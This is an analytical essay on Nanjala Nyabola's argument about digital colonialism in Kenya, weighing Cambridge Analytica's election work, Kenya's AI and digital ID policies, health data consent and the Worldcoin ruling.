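# Nanjala Nyabola on data extraction, digital colonialism and Africa's place in AI governance

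## Who Nyabola is and what she means by digital colonialism

Nanjala Nyabola is a Kenyan writer and researcher based in Nairobi. She studies how digital technology changes politics in Africa and who profits from the change. According to ThinkND's *Meet the Guest*, she has degrees in African studies and political science (Birmingham), African studies and forced migration (Oxford) and law (Harvard). She is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which says she has held fellowships and research posts at institutions including Stanford University, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, and has led research on human rights and digital rights for several projects. Her first book, *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018), follows Kenyan politics online from the violent 2007 election to the annulled 2017 election.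 Since then she has written a 2021 report on AI in Kenya, run a project to create Kiswahili words for digital rights, and turned to international regulation. *Can African Feminist Philosophy Inform a Holistic Multilateral Approach* (Nyabola, 2026) proposes African feminism as a basis for shared rules on social media.

Digital colonialism is the claim that foreign control of digital technology and data reproduces the unequal relations of colonial rule. Kenya is a natural place to look for it, as a former colony that became independent in 1963 and had one of Africa's liveliest technology scenes by the 2010s. In *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2019), an interview with Britain's Institute of Development Studies named after her book, Nyabola put mobile money transactions in 2016 at a third of Kenya's GDP. About ten million Kenyans used WhatsApp by 2018. Yet Kenya had no general data protection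 law until late 2019, so for years people gave personal data to foreign-owned platforms with little legal control over what happened to it.

### Her definition

The title of the 2018 book's eighth chapter, "Politics, predators and profit: ethnicity, hate speech and digital colonialism", pairs foreign business with Kenya's own ethnic politics. Priyanka deSouza explains the argument in a review for the London School of Economics. Profit-driven North American companies own the platforms on which Kenyans argue about politics. Anyone with enough money can manipulate those platforms with fake accounts, smear campaigns and false stories, shaping people's opinions without their consent. Both the governing party and the opposition relied on IT experts in the 2017 campaign. According to deSouza, Nyabola warns that such methods, in a country without a data privacy law, have opened a new frontier of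 neo-colonialism, the older term for indirect control over a formally independent country.

*How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica*, an article in The Conversation about press coverage of the British political consultancy that worked for Kenya's president, gives a more compact definition, paraphrasing Nyabola. It describes digital colonialism as outsiders exploiting African countries for gain without caring whether they endanger the people there or weaken the institutions. Because this definition depends on foreign gain and indifference to harm, not on data, it would equally cover a foreign consultancy that inflamed an election using only posters.

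Nyabola told IDS how political campaigns use data. Parties pay to harvest information from social media users, often through games and surveys that look harmless. Facebook can infer a great deal more from the pages people like, the advertisements they click on and the people they talk to. A campaign then buys access to Facebook's advertising system and sends different messages to small groups of voters, a practice called microtargeting. Two Kenyans can vote in the same election having seen entirely different accounts of what is at stake, and neither knows what the other has seen. She regards this as a danger to life in a country where political disputes have led to killings. She asked whether Western corporations should be free to involve themselves so deeply in campaigns where no law could hold them culpable for a death.

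Nyabola makes her fullest case for the word "colonial" in a later work, *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy* (2024). She starts from the premise that an economic system is colonial if it treats the people of poorer countries primarily as labour and their territories primarily as raw materials. Applying this to data, she argues that a digital policy treats people as a source of material if it exists to make extraction possible and ignores how they live and what extraction does to them. She says such a policy dehumanises them and prolongs the colonial relation.

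Nyabola borrows the term "coloniality" from the sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel, who uses it for colonial situations that persist after colonial administrations have gone. She argues that Western technology companies and the Kenyan state both sustain such a situation. The companies influence policy to protect their access to data, labour and other inputs. The state is committed to what she calls developmentalism, the belief that all societies move along one line towards the condition of Europe and North America and that the right purchases and policies will push them forward. "Maendeleo", the Kiswahili word for development, has been central to Kenyan state policy since Daniel arap Moi's presidency in the 1980s, and the state now seeks it through digital goods. She complains that nobody in government has spelled out what a developed Kenya would look like.

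She also takes the long absence of a data protection law as a sign that the state preferred to treat citizens as sources of data rather than protect their rights. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the bill was debated and delayed for several years, and indifference, lobbying or a slow legislature could also explain the delay.

In her 2018 and 2019 texts, Nyabola mostly blamed foreign firms with local clients. By 2024 she focused on Kenyan public policy and wrote more about coloniality than colonialism. Her later argument is harder to refute by pointing out that a Kenyan signed the contract, and it is less clearly a complaint about foreigners.

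### How others use the term

Michael Kwet, a scholar of technology and empire, sees digital colonialism as a problem of ownership. According to Data-Pop Alliance's *The Return of East India Companies*, he argues that American multinationals are re-colonising poorer countries through their dominance over network connections, software and hardware. On this view, the remedy has to address who owns that technology.

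Danielle Coleman's *Digital Colonialism* (2019), a University of Michigan law paper, describes a modern "Scramble for Africa" in which large technology companies extract, analyse and own user data for profit and market influence, with very little benefit to the people who supply it. The companies get access to the data through Western-owned infrastructure, and weak laws let them use it. As of 2017, only seventeen African countries had comprehensive data protection legislation. Coleman thinks even strong laws would not be enough to restrain firms with this much control.

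Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the broadest definition. In their book *The Costs of Connection*, "data colonialism" means the appropriation of human life through data, which they treat as the present-day counterpart of the seizure of land and raw materials over five centuries. Africa is one of many places where this happens.

Couldry and Nyabola spoke on a panel in March 2022. The transcript, published in *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues, 2023), shows how their approaches to taking back power differ. Couldry described a massive concentration of power over the design of the internet, the resourcing of AI and the business models of platforms, and wanted control of every layer moved closer to local communities. Nyabola called decolonisation an active process of taking back power, but she said that many of the digital rights problems in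 Kenya are political and social, and that people can resolve them through awareness, education and inclusion.

Her account differs from the rest mostly in its attention to domestic politics. She told IDS that Kenya has a digital face, quick to take up new tools, and an analogue face, made up of corruption, manipulated elections and leaders who refuse to give way to a new generation. The two conflict, and more technology does not determine which prevails. Her example in the book is the presidential election of August 2017. The electoral commission deployed 40,883 tablets to identify voters by their biometrics, and a transmission system reported results during the count. Nyabola watched the running total of rejected ballots climb to 400,454. The commission later verified 81,000 and, before the Supreme Court, dismissed the figures on the screens as "statistics". The court annulled the election.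 Asking who owns the hardware, as Kwet does, would explain little of this, because the failure Nyabola describes lay in a Kenyan institution and the politics around it.

Nyabola also applies the idea of imperial power to non-Europeans. At the 2022 panel, she pointed out that many people in Ethiopia regard Amharic as an imperial language, although it did not come from outside.

Nyabola's work is also distinctive for its attention to what Africans do with technology. During the 2017 election, Kenyans on Twitter photographed the results posted at polling stations and compared them with the broadcast totals. Activists used WhatsApp to document police violence that the police would otherwise have denied. Feminists who had no place in the newspapers organised online for seats in public bodies. Nyabola sees a possible advantage in Kenyans using platforms that nobody designed for them. As deSouza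 reports, the software took no account of ethnicity, which made it easier for people to come together across ethnic lines. *Colouring inside the Politically Personal*, a review in the Nigerian magazine The Republic, called the book a celebration of agency. Nyabola returned to the theme in an interview with The Republic (2025), objecting that people talk about technology in Africa as if it fixed things by itself, without Africans taking any part. She extended the complaint to the promises now made for AI.

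### The dispute over the word

All this activity makes the word "colonialism" harder to justify. Kenyans chose WhatsApp and mobile money and gained from both, whereas colonial district officers were imposed on them with the backing of soldiers. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay has explained that the charge puzzles so many Africans because digital technology arrived as a solution to the continent's missing infrastructure, and people welcomed it enthusiastically, without the shock of military-backed conquest. If a relationship is voluntary and useful to both sides, "unequal trade" might describe it better, and critics can fairly say that "colonialism" uses the horror of conquest to condemn something different.

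One answer is that infrastructure can benefit Africans and still be extractive. *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams* (2021), a report by the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, compares today's digital infrastructure to colonial railways and ports. Africans could ride the trains, but the lines existed to carry raw materials to the coast for export. Pollicy argues that technology companies now build in Africa for a similar purpose, to extract data.

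Another answer is that the choice may not be free or informed. Ben Mkalama and Ragnet (2025), in *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah*, observe that Kenyans who cannot afford to pay for digital services give up their data instead. Nyabola adds that people cannot agree to what they do not know about, and someone who fills in a Facebook quiz has not agreed to help a political campaign. People may have no choice at all when dealing with the state. Kenyans must go online, in English, to get a driving licence or register for taxes, and those without a computer pay a cybercafe attendant to do it for them, which Nyabola calls a tax on the poor.

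Nyabola can reply most directly from her own theory, by denying that force is the defining feature of colonialism. If coloniality means treating a population as a source of material, then conquest was one way of establishing that relation and a terms-of-service agreement can be another. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that the two are equally violent, and it makes the term apply to a Kenyan ministry as readily as to a Californian company. Readers who think colonialism must involve rule by outsiders will find that she is describing something else. The term is easiest to defend where a foreign party gains, local people bear the risk and no court can reach the party responsible, and hardest to defend where people knowingly trade some data for a service they value.

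### Three claims inside the argument

Whether or not the label "digital colonialism" fits, Nyabola's argument rests on factual claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Neema Iyer, the founder of Pollicy, similarly distinguishes extracting data from testing unfinished products in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Nyabola claims that companies and governments extract data from Africans. Collecting data is extraction only if the profit and control go elsewhere and the people concerned have not given informed consent, meaning agreement based on an understanding of what will happen to the data. Collection alone does not qualify, since every clinic and tax office collects data.

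She also claims that foreign firms use African populations as a testing ground. She told IDS without qualification that Cambridge Analytica tested tactics in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa before using them in the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. DeSouza says more cautiously that the firm is "believed" to have used Kenya this way. The testing claim needs evidence that the firm tried a technique in one market, learned from the result and used it in another, not just that it worked in Kenya before America. Nyabola insists that what happened to Kenyans would matter even if the tactics had never reached the West.

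Her remaining claim is that Africans are largely absent from making the rules for technology, though she does not think this is inevitable. By her account, Germany forced Facebook to moderate German content inside Germany at a time when a single person, living outside Ethiopia, moderated everything in Amharic. She concluded that the companies will give way under enough political pressure, and wondered how African governments could come to protect their people as firmly. But giving governments a say in the rules would only partly address her complaint. In the 2024 paper, she wants people themselves to shape the role of digital technology in their lives, rather than leave it to the state or the priorities of richer countries.

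## Cambridge Analytica in Kenya's elections

The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked on both of Uhuru Kenyatta's successful campaigns for president of Kenya, in 2013 and 2017. It became notorious in March 2018, when newspapers reported that it had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users to influence American voters. That month, Channel 4 News in Britain also broadcast secret recordings of its executives boasting about their work abroad, including in Kenya. The case is Nyabola's main example of a foreign firm trying out political techniques on Africans. Much of the public record of the Kenyan work comes from the firm itself, which had reason to exaggerate that work to customers and play it down to journalists.

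### The 2013 campaign

Kenyans still remembered the violence that followed the 2007 election when they voted in March 2013. The disputed 2007 result had set off ethnic fighting that killed at least 1,100 people. Kenyatta and his running mate, William Ruto, had been on opposite sides in 2007, and both faced charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court.

Cambridge Analytica worked for Kenyatta's party, The National Alliance. The firm combined online data with 47,000 on-the-ground surveys, according to its own website, which Bright (2017) cites in the BBC report *After Trump, "big data" firm Cambridge Analytica is now working in Kenya*. From these it built a profile of the electorate and a strategy "based on the electorate's needs (jobs) and fears (tribal violence)". According to another part of the firm's case study, quoted in Global Voices' *Data and Democracy*, the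 consultants decided that young people were an underused asset for the party and designed a social media campaign to attract them.

Mark Turnbull, a managing director at Cambridge Analytica, told Channel 4's undercover reporter about two rounds of 50,000 surveys, the first of which African Arguments (2020) dates to 2013. The figure of 47,000 also comes from the firm and probably refers to the same survey, which Turnbull rounded up in conversation.

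A bigger problem is that African Arguments gets the order of events wrong. It says that Cambridge Analytica was incorporated in Delaware on 31 December 2013, "two months before" the Kenyan election, but the election had taken place almost ten months earlier. The firm working in Kenya must have been the parent company, SCL, and AfriCommons' *Carter Center, NDI, EUEOM and other International Observers should follow up on Cambridge Analytica* (2018) uses that name. ICO (2020), the final account that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office gave Parliament of its investigation, says that the SCL group mostly operated under the brand "Cambridge Analytica". People who say that Cambridge Analytica tested its methods in Kenya in 2013 are therefore crediting the brand with work that SCL did before the brand's American company existed.

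### The 2017 contract and the two votes

On 10 May 2017 the Kenyan newspaper The Star reported that Kenyatta's new Jubilee Party had hired Cambridge Analytica for his re-election campaign. State House officials denied it. Privacy International's *Voter Profiling in the 2017 Kenyan Election* (2017) gave the price as a reported $6 million for three months' work, and most later accounts repeat the sum. Nation.Africa's *Agent in Jubilee's 2017 Jubilee poll victory opens up* reports that Alexandra Phillips, a British contractor who wrote speeches for Kenyatta and later became a Brexit Party politician, said in a recorded interview that the contract was worth £300,000 a month and would add up to around $6 million. At that rate, $6 million would have paid for about fifteen months, not three, so either the total or the reported length of the contract may be wrong.

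Phillips also trained the president's press team. She said she had been told to say, if anyone asked, that she was in Kenya as an air hostess. Turnbull claimed on camera that the firm had rebranded the party twice, written its manifesto and speeches, and staged "just about every element of his campaign". After the broadcast, the party admitted to hiring SCL, but only for branding, according to Africanews' *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding* (2018).

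The ugliest material of the campaign was a set of online videos called The Real Raila. They predicted chaos if the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, won, and one portrayed him as a sympathiser of the Somali militant group Al-Shabaab. Privacy International, a British campaign group, traced the videos to Harris Media, a Texas agency, though many people blame Cambridge Analytica, as did The EastAfrican's *Revealed* (2018). Privacy International's *Further questions on Cambridge Analytica's involvement in the 2017 Kenyan Elections* explains that the people behind the videos bought advertising against Google search terms, so that at one point a Kenyan who looked up "Kenyan election date" found an inflammatory video at the top of the results. Cambridge Analytica denied any connection with Harris Media. A hidden subcontract is possible, since Turnbull had talked on camera about working through companies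 with other names, but nobody has produced one.

Another foreign company, the French firm OT-Morpho, supplied the electoral commission with the system that identified voters by their biometrics and sent in the results. African Arguments puts the commission's spending at $25 per voter. *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*, Nyabola's (2018) article for the American magazine The Nation, reports that a third of the servers failed days before the poll. She adds that OT-Morpho kept a copy of the voter register as its own property. If so, this is a clearer case of data extraction than anything yet shown about Cambridge Analytica, because Kenyans who wanted to vote had little choice about giving up the data.

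Kenyatta won the August election by 1.4 million votes, but the Supreme Court annulled the result. According to African Arguments, the court found irregularities and illegalities in how the commission transmitted the results. Its reasons did not concern anything a campaign consultant might have done. Odinga boycotted the rerun on 26 October, saying that nobody had fixed the system. Kenyatta took 98 per cent of the vote, and turnout fell from 79 per cent to 38.

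### Nyabola's argument

In the Nation article, Nyabola places Cambridge Analytica in a long line of Western consultants hired by African politicians, and calls firms that combine data analysis with public relations "a dime a dozen". The American lobbyist Paul Manafort, later a leading figure in Donald Trump's campaign, helped rebrand the Angolan guerrilla leader Jonas Savimbi and secure American military aid for him. The London firm Bell Pottinger stirred up racial tension in South Africa to distract from questions about corruption. Nyabola argues that the technology is new, however, and that it worsens existing prejudices without careful regulation.

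Nyabola's evidence of harm is partly personal. A well-educated, middle-class friend told her that she feared an Odinga victory because she believed he meant to massacre her ethnic group. The friend had got this belief entirely from online material, none of which Nyabola saw until she looked for it as a researcher.

In the IDS interview she compares social media with the local-language radio stations that spread hate speech before the 2007 violence. Kenya had gone from a single national broadcaster to 178 stations in many languages, and the regulator could not listen to them all. She also describes the smokescreen, in which a government starts or encourages a harmless online craze to crowd out bad news. Her example is "Githeri Man", a voter photographed in 2017 eating beans and maize from a plastic bag in the queue, though she does not show that anyone planned the craze. He became a sensation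 and received a national honour while, she says, people stopped asking about ballot stuffing and the killing of the electoral commission's head of technology.

In an interview, Nyabola said that smokescreens and other ways of manipulating opinion online are "tweaked and tested" elsewhere and then "re-imported back to the West". She insisted in the same interview that the harm to Kenyans matters in itself.

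### Was Kenya a testing ground?

SCL had worked elsewhere before Kenya. Powerbase's *SCL Elections* lists a project to profile the electorate in Nepal in 2008 and a full parliamentary campaign in St Kitts and Nevis in 2010. The Wire's *UK House of Commons Report on Disinformation and 'Fake News' Mentions India* adds a 2010 state election in Bihar, India, where the job was to find swing voters. Voter profiling did not begin in poor countries, either. Barack Obama's campaign reportedly held as many as a thousand pieces of information on each American voter in 2008. Nyabola's word "re-imported" is consistent with that history, and her claim requires only that the African work came before the Western work. The 2013 campaign did, but the 2017 campaign came after both the Brexit referendum and Trump's election, so it cannot have been a rehearsal for either.

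It is harder to establish whether the firm later used anything it learned in Kenya. The ICO's letter is the best evidence on the firm's methods, because the regulator's staff reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. The technique that made the firm famous began with a Facebook personality quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. The app collected data from about 300,000 users and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan used their "likes" to estimate personality traits. His company and SCL matched the results to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. SCL's models then scored some 30 million voters on matters such as partisanship so that campaigns could advertise to groups of similar people. SCL signed the contract for this data on 4 June 2014, fifteen months after Kenyatta's first victory, so the firm could not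 have tested Kogan's data on Kenyans in 2013.

The ICO also found that SCL did its modelling mostly with free, widely used software, and saw no sign of secret technology. It concluded that the firm had no part in the EU referendum campaign beyond early enquiries involving data on members of UKIP, the anti-EU party. Byline Times (2020) objected that informed critics had never accused the firm of working for the Leave side. But Nyabola had done so a year earlier. She told IDS that the tactics used in the Brexit vote were first tested in Africa, though the part about Brexit looks wrong.

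The American part is more plausible, since SCL certainly worked in the United States after Kenya. It might have brought a general approach with it, which was to survey people, find out what frightens them and write the messages accordingly. Turnbull described this to Channel 4 as the firm's way of working. But no public source shows SCL measuring the effect of a message in Kenya and then changing what it did in America. Researchers who studied press coverage of the scandal for The Conversation assert that the firm used African elections as a testing ground, but they also write that it is unclear exactly what it did in either Kenyan campaign. The evidence that the firm used Kenya as an advertisement is much clearer, because its website presented the 2013 victory to future clients.

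The ICO's letter does not describe what information the firm held on Kenyans. The investigators concentrated on Kogan's data and on British and American politics. Privacy International wrote to the firm's chief executive in May 2017 to ask about the firm's role in Kenya and how it was complying with data protection law, but got no reply.

### Did it change votes?

Gabrielle Lynch, Justin Willis and Nic Cheeseman, British academics who study African elections, think Cambridge Analytica's influence was hugely exaggerated. Before the 2017 vote, they set up Facebook profiles with different backgrounds to see which political advertisements each would receive. Every profile got the same negative line about Odinga, they report in *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa should be taken with a pinch of salt*, published in The Conversation. They add that in 2007 his rivals circulated flyers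 showing his head on the body of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, without the firm's help. They argue that candidates win votes by attending funerals, giving to churches and paying school fees, and that voters judge them on ethnicity, patronage and credibility.

Kenyan sceptics say much the same. A Nation.Africa columnist, in *The big Cambridge Analytica lie in Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections*, could not see how a consultant with a laptop in a Nairobi hotel would move some eight million people out of voting blocs built from large ethnic communities. Kipchumba Murkomen, a Jubilee senator, told reporters that vernacular radio had more influence than social media. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures on Facebook use support him. Nyabola herself wrote that only 5 million Kenyans were on Facebook in 2017, against more than 19 million registered voters, and that this limited reach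 might have saved the country from something worse.

The anthropologist Vito Laterza objects in *Cambridge Analytica, African Elections and Western Double Standards* that the firm offered a whole strategy of manipulation, of which targeted advertisements were only a part. He adds that Facebook users influence people around them who are not on Facebook, and that a few swing voters can decide a close race. The test profiles could not have picked up advertising on Google or the WhatsApp messages that, according to Privacy International, addressed Kenyans by constituency and polling station, details held in the voter register. Still, the profiles are direct evidence against the idea that different Kenyans were getting different political advertisements on Facebook, and Nyabola's only contrary evidence is her friend's experience.

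Laterza's point about close races fits 2013 better than 2017. A speaker in a British parliamentary debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Kenya: Presidential Election* (2013), gave the winning margin in 2013 as just 8,000 votes. Kenyatta cleared the 50 per cent he needed to avoid a runoff by that number, but he was far ahead of Odinga. Even a very small effect on voters could have spared him a second round, though nobody has shown that there was any effect. In 2017 the margin was much larger, the court threw out the result, and the opposition stayed away from the rerun, so persuasion explains little of how Kenyatta kept office. The ICO also found internal messages in which the firm's staff questioned the accuracy of its predictions, and judged that the predictions were probably much less reliable for people whose data had not been used to build the models.

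### What survives if the firm had little effect

If the firm moved few votes, Nyabola has to give up one of her arguments. In the Nation article she calls the more than 100 deaths in election-related violence in 2017 the "most accessible metric" of the impact of this kind of campaigning. They are a poor measure because far more people died after the 2007 election, before the firm arrived. *Ghosts of Cambridge Analytica in Kenya* (Tadesse, 2018) also says security forces killed dozens of the civilians who protested in 2017, and political advertising does not explain those killings.

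Nyabola's complaint about consent and accountability does not depend on whether Cambridge Analytica succeeded. A party secretly paid foreigners to study what Kenyans feared, and survey respondents may never have known what their answers were for. Kenya had no data protection law at the time. Privacy International points out that British law covered the firm's work abroad, but this was little use to Kenyans who did not know the firm was there.

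The secrecy itself also did damage. Privacy International warned before the vote that the mere belief that the firm was profiling people by ethnicity would add to the tension. Later that year, opposition bloggers published what they said was a leaked Cambridge Analytica memo about making members of the Luo, Odinga's ethnic group, "appear violent". It was a forgery, according to Global Voices. The memo could frighten people because Kenyans knew that the firm was working for the president and had no means of finding out what it was doing.

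### The Kenyan clients

The obvious objection to calling any of this colonial is that Kenyans chose the foreign companies themselves. Jubilee hired Cambridge Analytica, Odinga's coalition hired the American data firm Aristotle, and the electoral commission chose OT-Morpho. Kenyan authorities deported Aristotle's chief executive the day before the August vote. Kenyatta's side even had foreign help in appealing to anti-colonial feeling. According to African Arguments, the London public relations company BTP Advisers worked with Cambridge Analytica to present the charges at the International Criminal Court as neocolonialism.

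Nyabola accepts most of this. "None of this absolves the African leaders who contract with these firms," she writes in the Nation article. She says the politicians choose to spend the money, the companies heighten rhetoric that already exists, and "it wasn't a foreign company that delivered a faulty election". But she thinks firms hired by local politicians are still responsible for their part in leaving voters misinformed and alarmed, because a democracy needs accurate information.

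This division of blame is reasonable, but it means the case shows a Kenyan elite buying foreign help to influence its own citizens, rather than outsiders imposing their will on Kenya. The fee went abroad, while Kenyans bore the risk of violence. Better rules for foreign firms would solve only half of the problem, and the rest depends on politicians who were customers themselves. Odinga had threatened to sue Cambridge Analytica and Facebook over the propaganda against him. But in March 2018, shortly before the Channel 4 broadcast, he made a pact with Kenyatta, and Tadesse thought he would now be reluctant to endanger it by pursuing the matter.

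## Kenya's AI plans, health data and national identity database

In February 2018, Kenya's government appointed a task force to plan how the country should use AI and blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter in secret. In *Old Cracks, New Tech*, Nyabola (2021) examined the resulting policy for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance. She mostly had to judge the government's intentions, because in May 2021 it had no major AI project with measurable results. The government now uses an algorithm to set health-insurance premiums for millions of people.

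### The task force's plan

The task force's leaders included Bitange Ndemo, a former senior government official, and Juliana Rotich, a co-founder of the Nairobi technology hub iHub. Their 123-page report came out in July 2019. They saw corruption as the biggest obstacle to Kenya's development and hoped blockchain would reduce it by letting outsiders check public transactions. They wrote less about AI but thought it could shorten triage times in hospitals, forecast droughts and warn factories before machines failed.

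They wanted the government to extend the fibre-optic network, educate the public and create "regulatory sandboxes", in which it would suspend laws that stop companies from trying out new technology. With a sandbox, the government could be inviting companies to use Kenya as a testing ground, depending on which laws it suspends and who takes part. They also backed Huduma Namba, a single identity database that the rest of government could rely on.

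Nyabola's main criticism is that the AI plans relied on collecting vast amounts of data about citizens and then monetising it. The state would do most of the collecting, and the task force openly named profitability as a desirable result. The task force listed privacy violations, state surveillance, biased systems and mass unemployment in the civil service among the risks of AI, but Nyabola objects that these worries did not affect its plans for using the technology. She is convincing about the collection but less so about the monetising, because it is possible to profit from AI without selling citizens' data, and she identifies no buyer or price. Whether the plan amounted to extraction would have depended on contracts that did not yet exist.

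The government launched a national AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. Its priorities include developing a "data ecosystem", according to CIPESA's *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*. Eastleigh Voice's *Rights experts sound alarm on AI's potential to target activists* reports that the strategy also acknowledges the dangers of surveillance and misuse of personal information.

### Huduma Namba

By 2021 the government had begun to carry out only one of the task force's recommendations, the identity database. It announced the registration drive in February 2019. Everyone over the age of six living in Kenya was to hand over biometric data, as in India's Aadhaar scheme, and officials repeatedly threatened to deny services to people who did not register. They said little about how they would use the data, except that it would serve President Kenyatta's "Big Four" programme of healthcare, food security,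 manufacturing and housing.

Nyabola writes that Kenya's existing identity system discriminated against minority groups. Members of these groups sued the government, fearing that the new database would not address the old biases and arguing that the coercion was unconstitutional. She writes that the case forced the government to suspend the scheme and hastily pass the Data Protection Act of 2019, which gave effect to the right to privacy in Article 31 of the constitution. The episode also prompted her work on translating digital rights terms into Kiswahili.

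The government had therefore started collecting biometrics before it had a general law to protect them. People could not consent freely under threat of losing public services, or give informed consent when the purpose was so vague. The long-delayed bill passed within months of the registration drive, so a slow legislature cannot fully explain the wait. This supports Nyabola's later claim that the state had preferred to do without such a law.

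The government continued its digital ID plans under a new name, Maisha Namba. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, reports that the scheme had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026. A court had halted it until August 2024, and objections about data protection continue. The government is also building up the records behind its identity systems. Ibrahim (2026), in *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*, reports that officials digitised 42 million civil registration records in a single financial year.

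People can now take complaints to a data protection regulator, but its powers are uncertain. In November 2026 the High Court set aside the regulator's award of 1.25 million shillings against a clinic over CCTV because there had been no hearing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* that the judge also said the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages. The order about the cameras stands, and the regulator will rehear the complaint in January 2027.

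### Health data and consent

Nyabola describes a project by the University of Helsinki and Kenya's Kinondo Health Centre that uses AI to find abnormal cells in Pap smears before cancer develops. Kenya has few pathologists, and in early results the AI was nearly as accurate as highly trained experts. She is more critical of a 2019 study that used machine learning to identify people at high risk of HIV. The study counted being a young woman as a sign of risk, but the groups most at risk change over the course of an epidemic, so relying on a model that fits one period could later direct help to the wrong people.

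Nyabola's separate charge of extraction is that university consortia developed some of the technologies the task force singled out, then set up private companies to profit from them, although Kenyans had supplied the data for free. She does not name the consortia or link the charge to the cervical-screening study or the HIV study, so readers cannot check it against a particular company.

Besides her objection about payment, Nyabola argues that people cannot give truly informed consent if nobody has explained the full dimensions of the technology. This standard is hard to meet because researchers often do not know at the start what their work will lead to. She acknowledges that medical and ethical oversight boards supervised large deployments, though much of the data collection came before the Data Protection Act. A workable version of her standard would require researchers to ask for consent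 again when a study turns into a business, because someone who agreed to help a university find a cure has not necessarily agreed to help a company sell it.

### Which uses of AI she accepts

Nyabola accepts industrial uses of AI that improve people's access to goods and services without interfering with their rights or reducing them to data points. In such cases, she says, AI "can and does improve processes overall". She includes agriculture among these uses, and one of her case studies is Twiga Foods, a Kenyan start-up that uses AI to organise the supply of produce to small retailers. She wants much more caution where AI affects political and social rights, as in policing, surveillance or the media, and says a human must be able to intervene there in the interests of justice.

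The line is harder to draw than this suggests, because Twiga also uses its records to decide which customers get credit, and a trader wrongly refused may lose a livelihood. Nyabola's own test mentions economic rights, so it is better to judge a system by what its decisions can do to a person than by its industry. A cervical-screening tool that refers doubtful slides to a doctor could then be acceptable even though it deals with patients, while a credit score that nobody can challenge would not be.

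### Local data without extraction

The task force warned that AI developers have little Kenyan data to work with. Many systems therefore learn from data on other, dissimilar countries and may work badly or even dangerously in Kenya. Nyabola reports this warning and makes a similar point about platforms whose designers do not understand the societies that use them. The obvious remedy, gathering more data from Kenyans, could enable the extraction she fears. She calls for legal research, training for Kenyan analysts and a framework for applying the Data Protection Act to AI, but does not say on what terms anyone should collect training data.

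The government could resolve part of the conflict by treating model training and population registration as separate tasks. Developers need data that represent Kenyans, but for many purposes a well-designed sample survey can provide this without collecting everyone's name and fingerprints, so training needs alone do not justify a universal biometric database.

Nyabola's objections suggest terms for collecting the data that developers do need. People should be able to refuse without losing a service. Collectors should explain the purpose in a language people understand, and ask permission again before using the data commercially. An independent body should assess the risks before collection starts, and anyone harmed should have a cheap way to get compensation. Kenyan institutions should keep access to the data and get part of the benefit, perhaps through lower prices for the finished product.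 The main difficulty is that poor or distrustful people may refuse more often than others, and a system built without their data may serve them badly. Collectors would have to spend time and money winning their trust, because compulsion would defeat the purpose of asking for consent.

### Worldcoin's iris scans

Nyabola's report predates the disputes over Worldcoin, American health aid and insurance premiums, so applying her argument to them is inference, not her recorded opinion.

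Worldcoin, a foreign cryptocurrency project, scanned Kenyans' irises and gave them tokens worth about 7,000 shillings. Kenya suspended the project in 2023. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes findings that the project had not properly informed people, used the payment to induce consent and stored the data outside Kenya. The regulator ruled in September 2023 that Worldcoin's operating company, Tools for Humanity, had breached the right to privacy.

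The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, then took the case to the High Court. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili held that consent induced with cryptocurrency was invalid, and that Worldcoin had collected the scans without a proper data protection impact assessment, which the 2019 Act requires. She ordered the company to delete the data within seven days under the regulator's supervision, as allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data* reports. More than eight months later, the regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans' Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026).

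This is close to a textbook case of data extraction by a foreign company. It also shows how much the law had changed since Cambridge Analytica's time. A statute that Nyabola credits largely to the Huduma Namba lawsuit gave a Kenyan judge the power to stop the company and make it delete the data it had taken.

The ruling also complicates her complaint that Kenyans supplied health data for nothing. Worldcoin paid people for their data, and the payment helped to invalidate their consent. Offering cash to poor people may make it harder for them to refuse, so a fair share of the benefit would have to reach them in some other way, such as cheaper treatment for everyone.

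### The health agreement with the United States

Kenya and the United States signed a health agreement on 4 December 2025. Africanews' *Despite outrage, Kenya and U.S. launch $1.6 billion health programme* (2026) describes a five-year programme to strengthen disease surveillance and healthcare. Other reports put the total at $2.5 billion, probably because they include Kenya's own spending.

The American government had shut down its aid agency, USAID, early in 2025, abruptly cutting off health programmes around the world. Human Rights Watch's *Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026) assessed the agreements that Kenya and six other African countries then signed with the United States. It concluded that the US was making aid conditional on broad access to surveillance data and on rights to pathogen samples and data for drug development. The State Department posted Kenya's agreement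 online in March 2026 and removed it within days.

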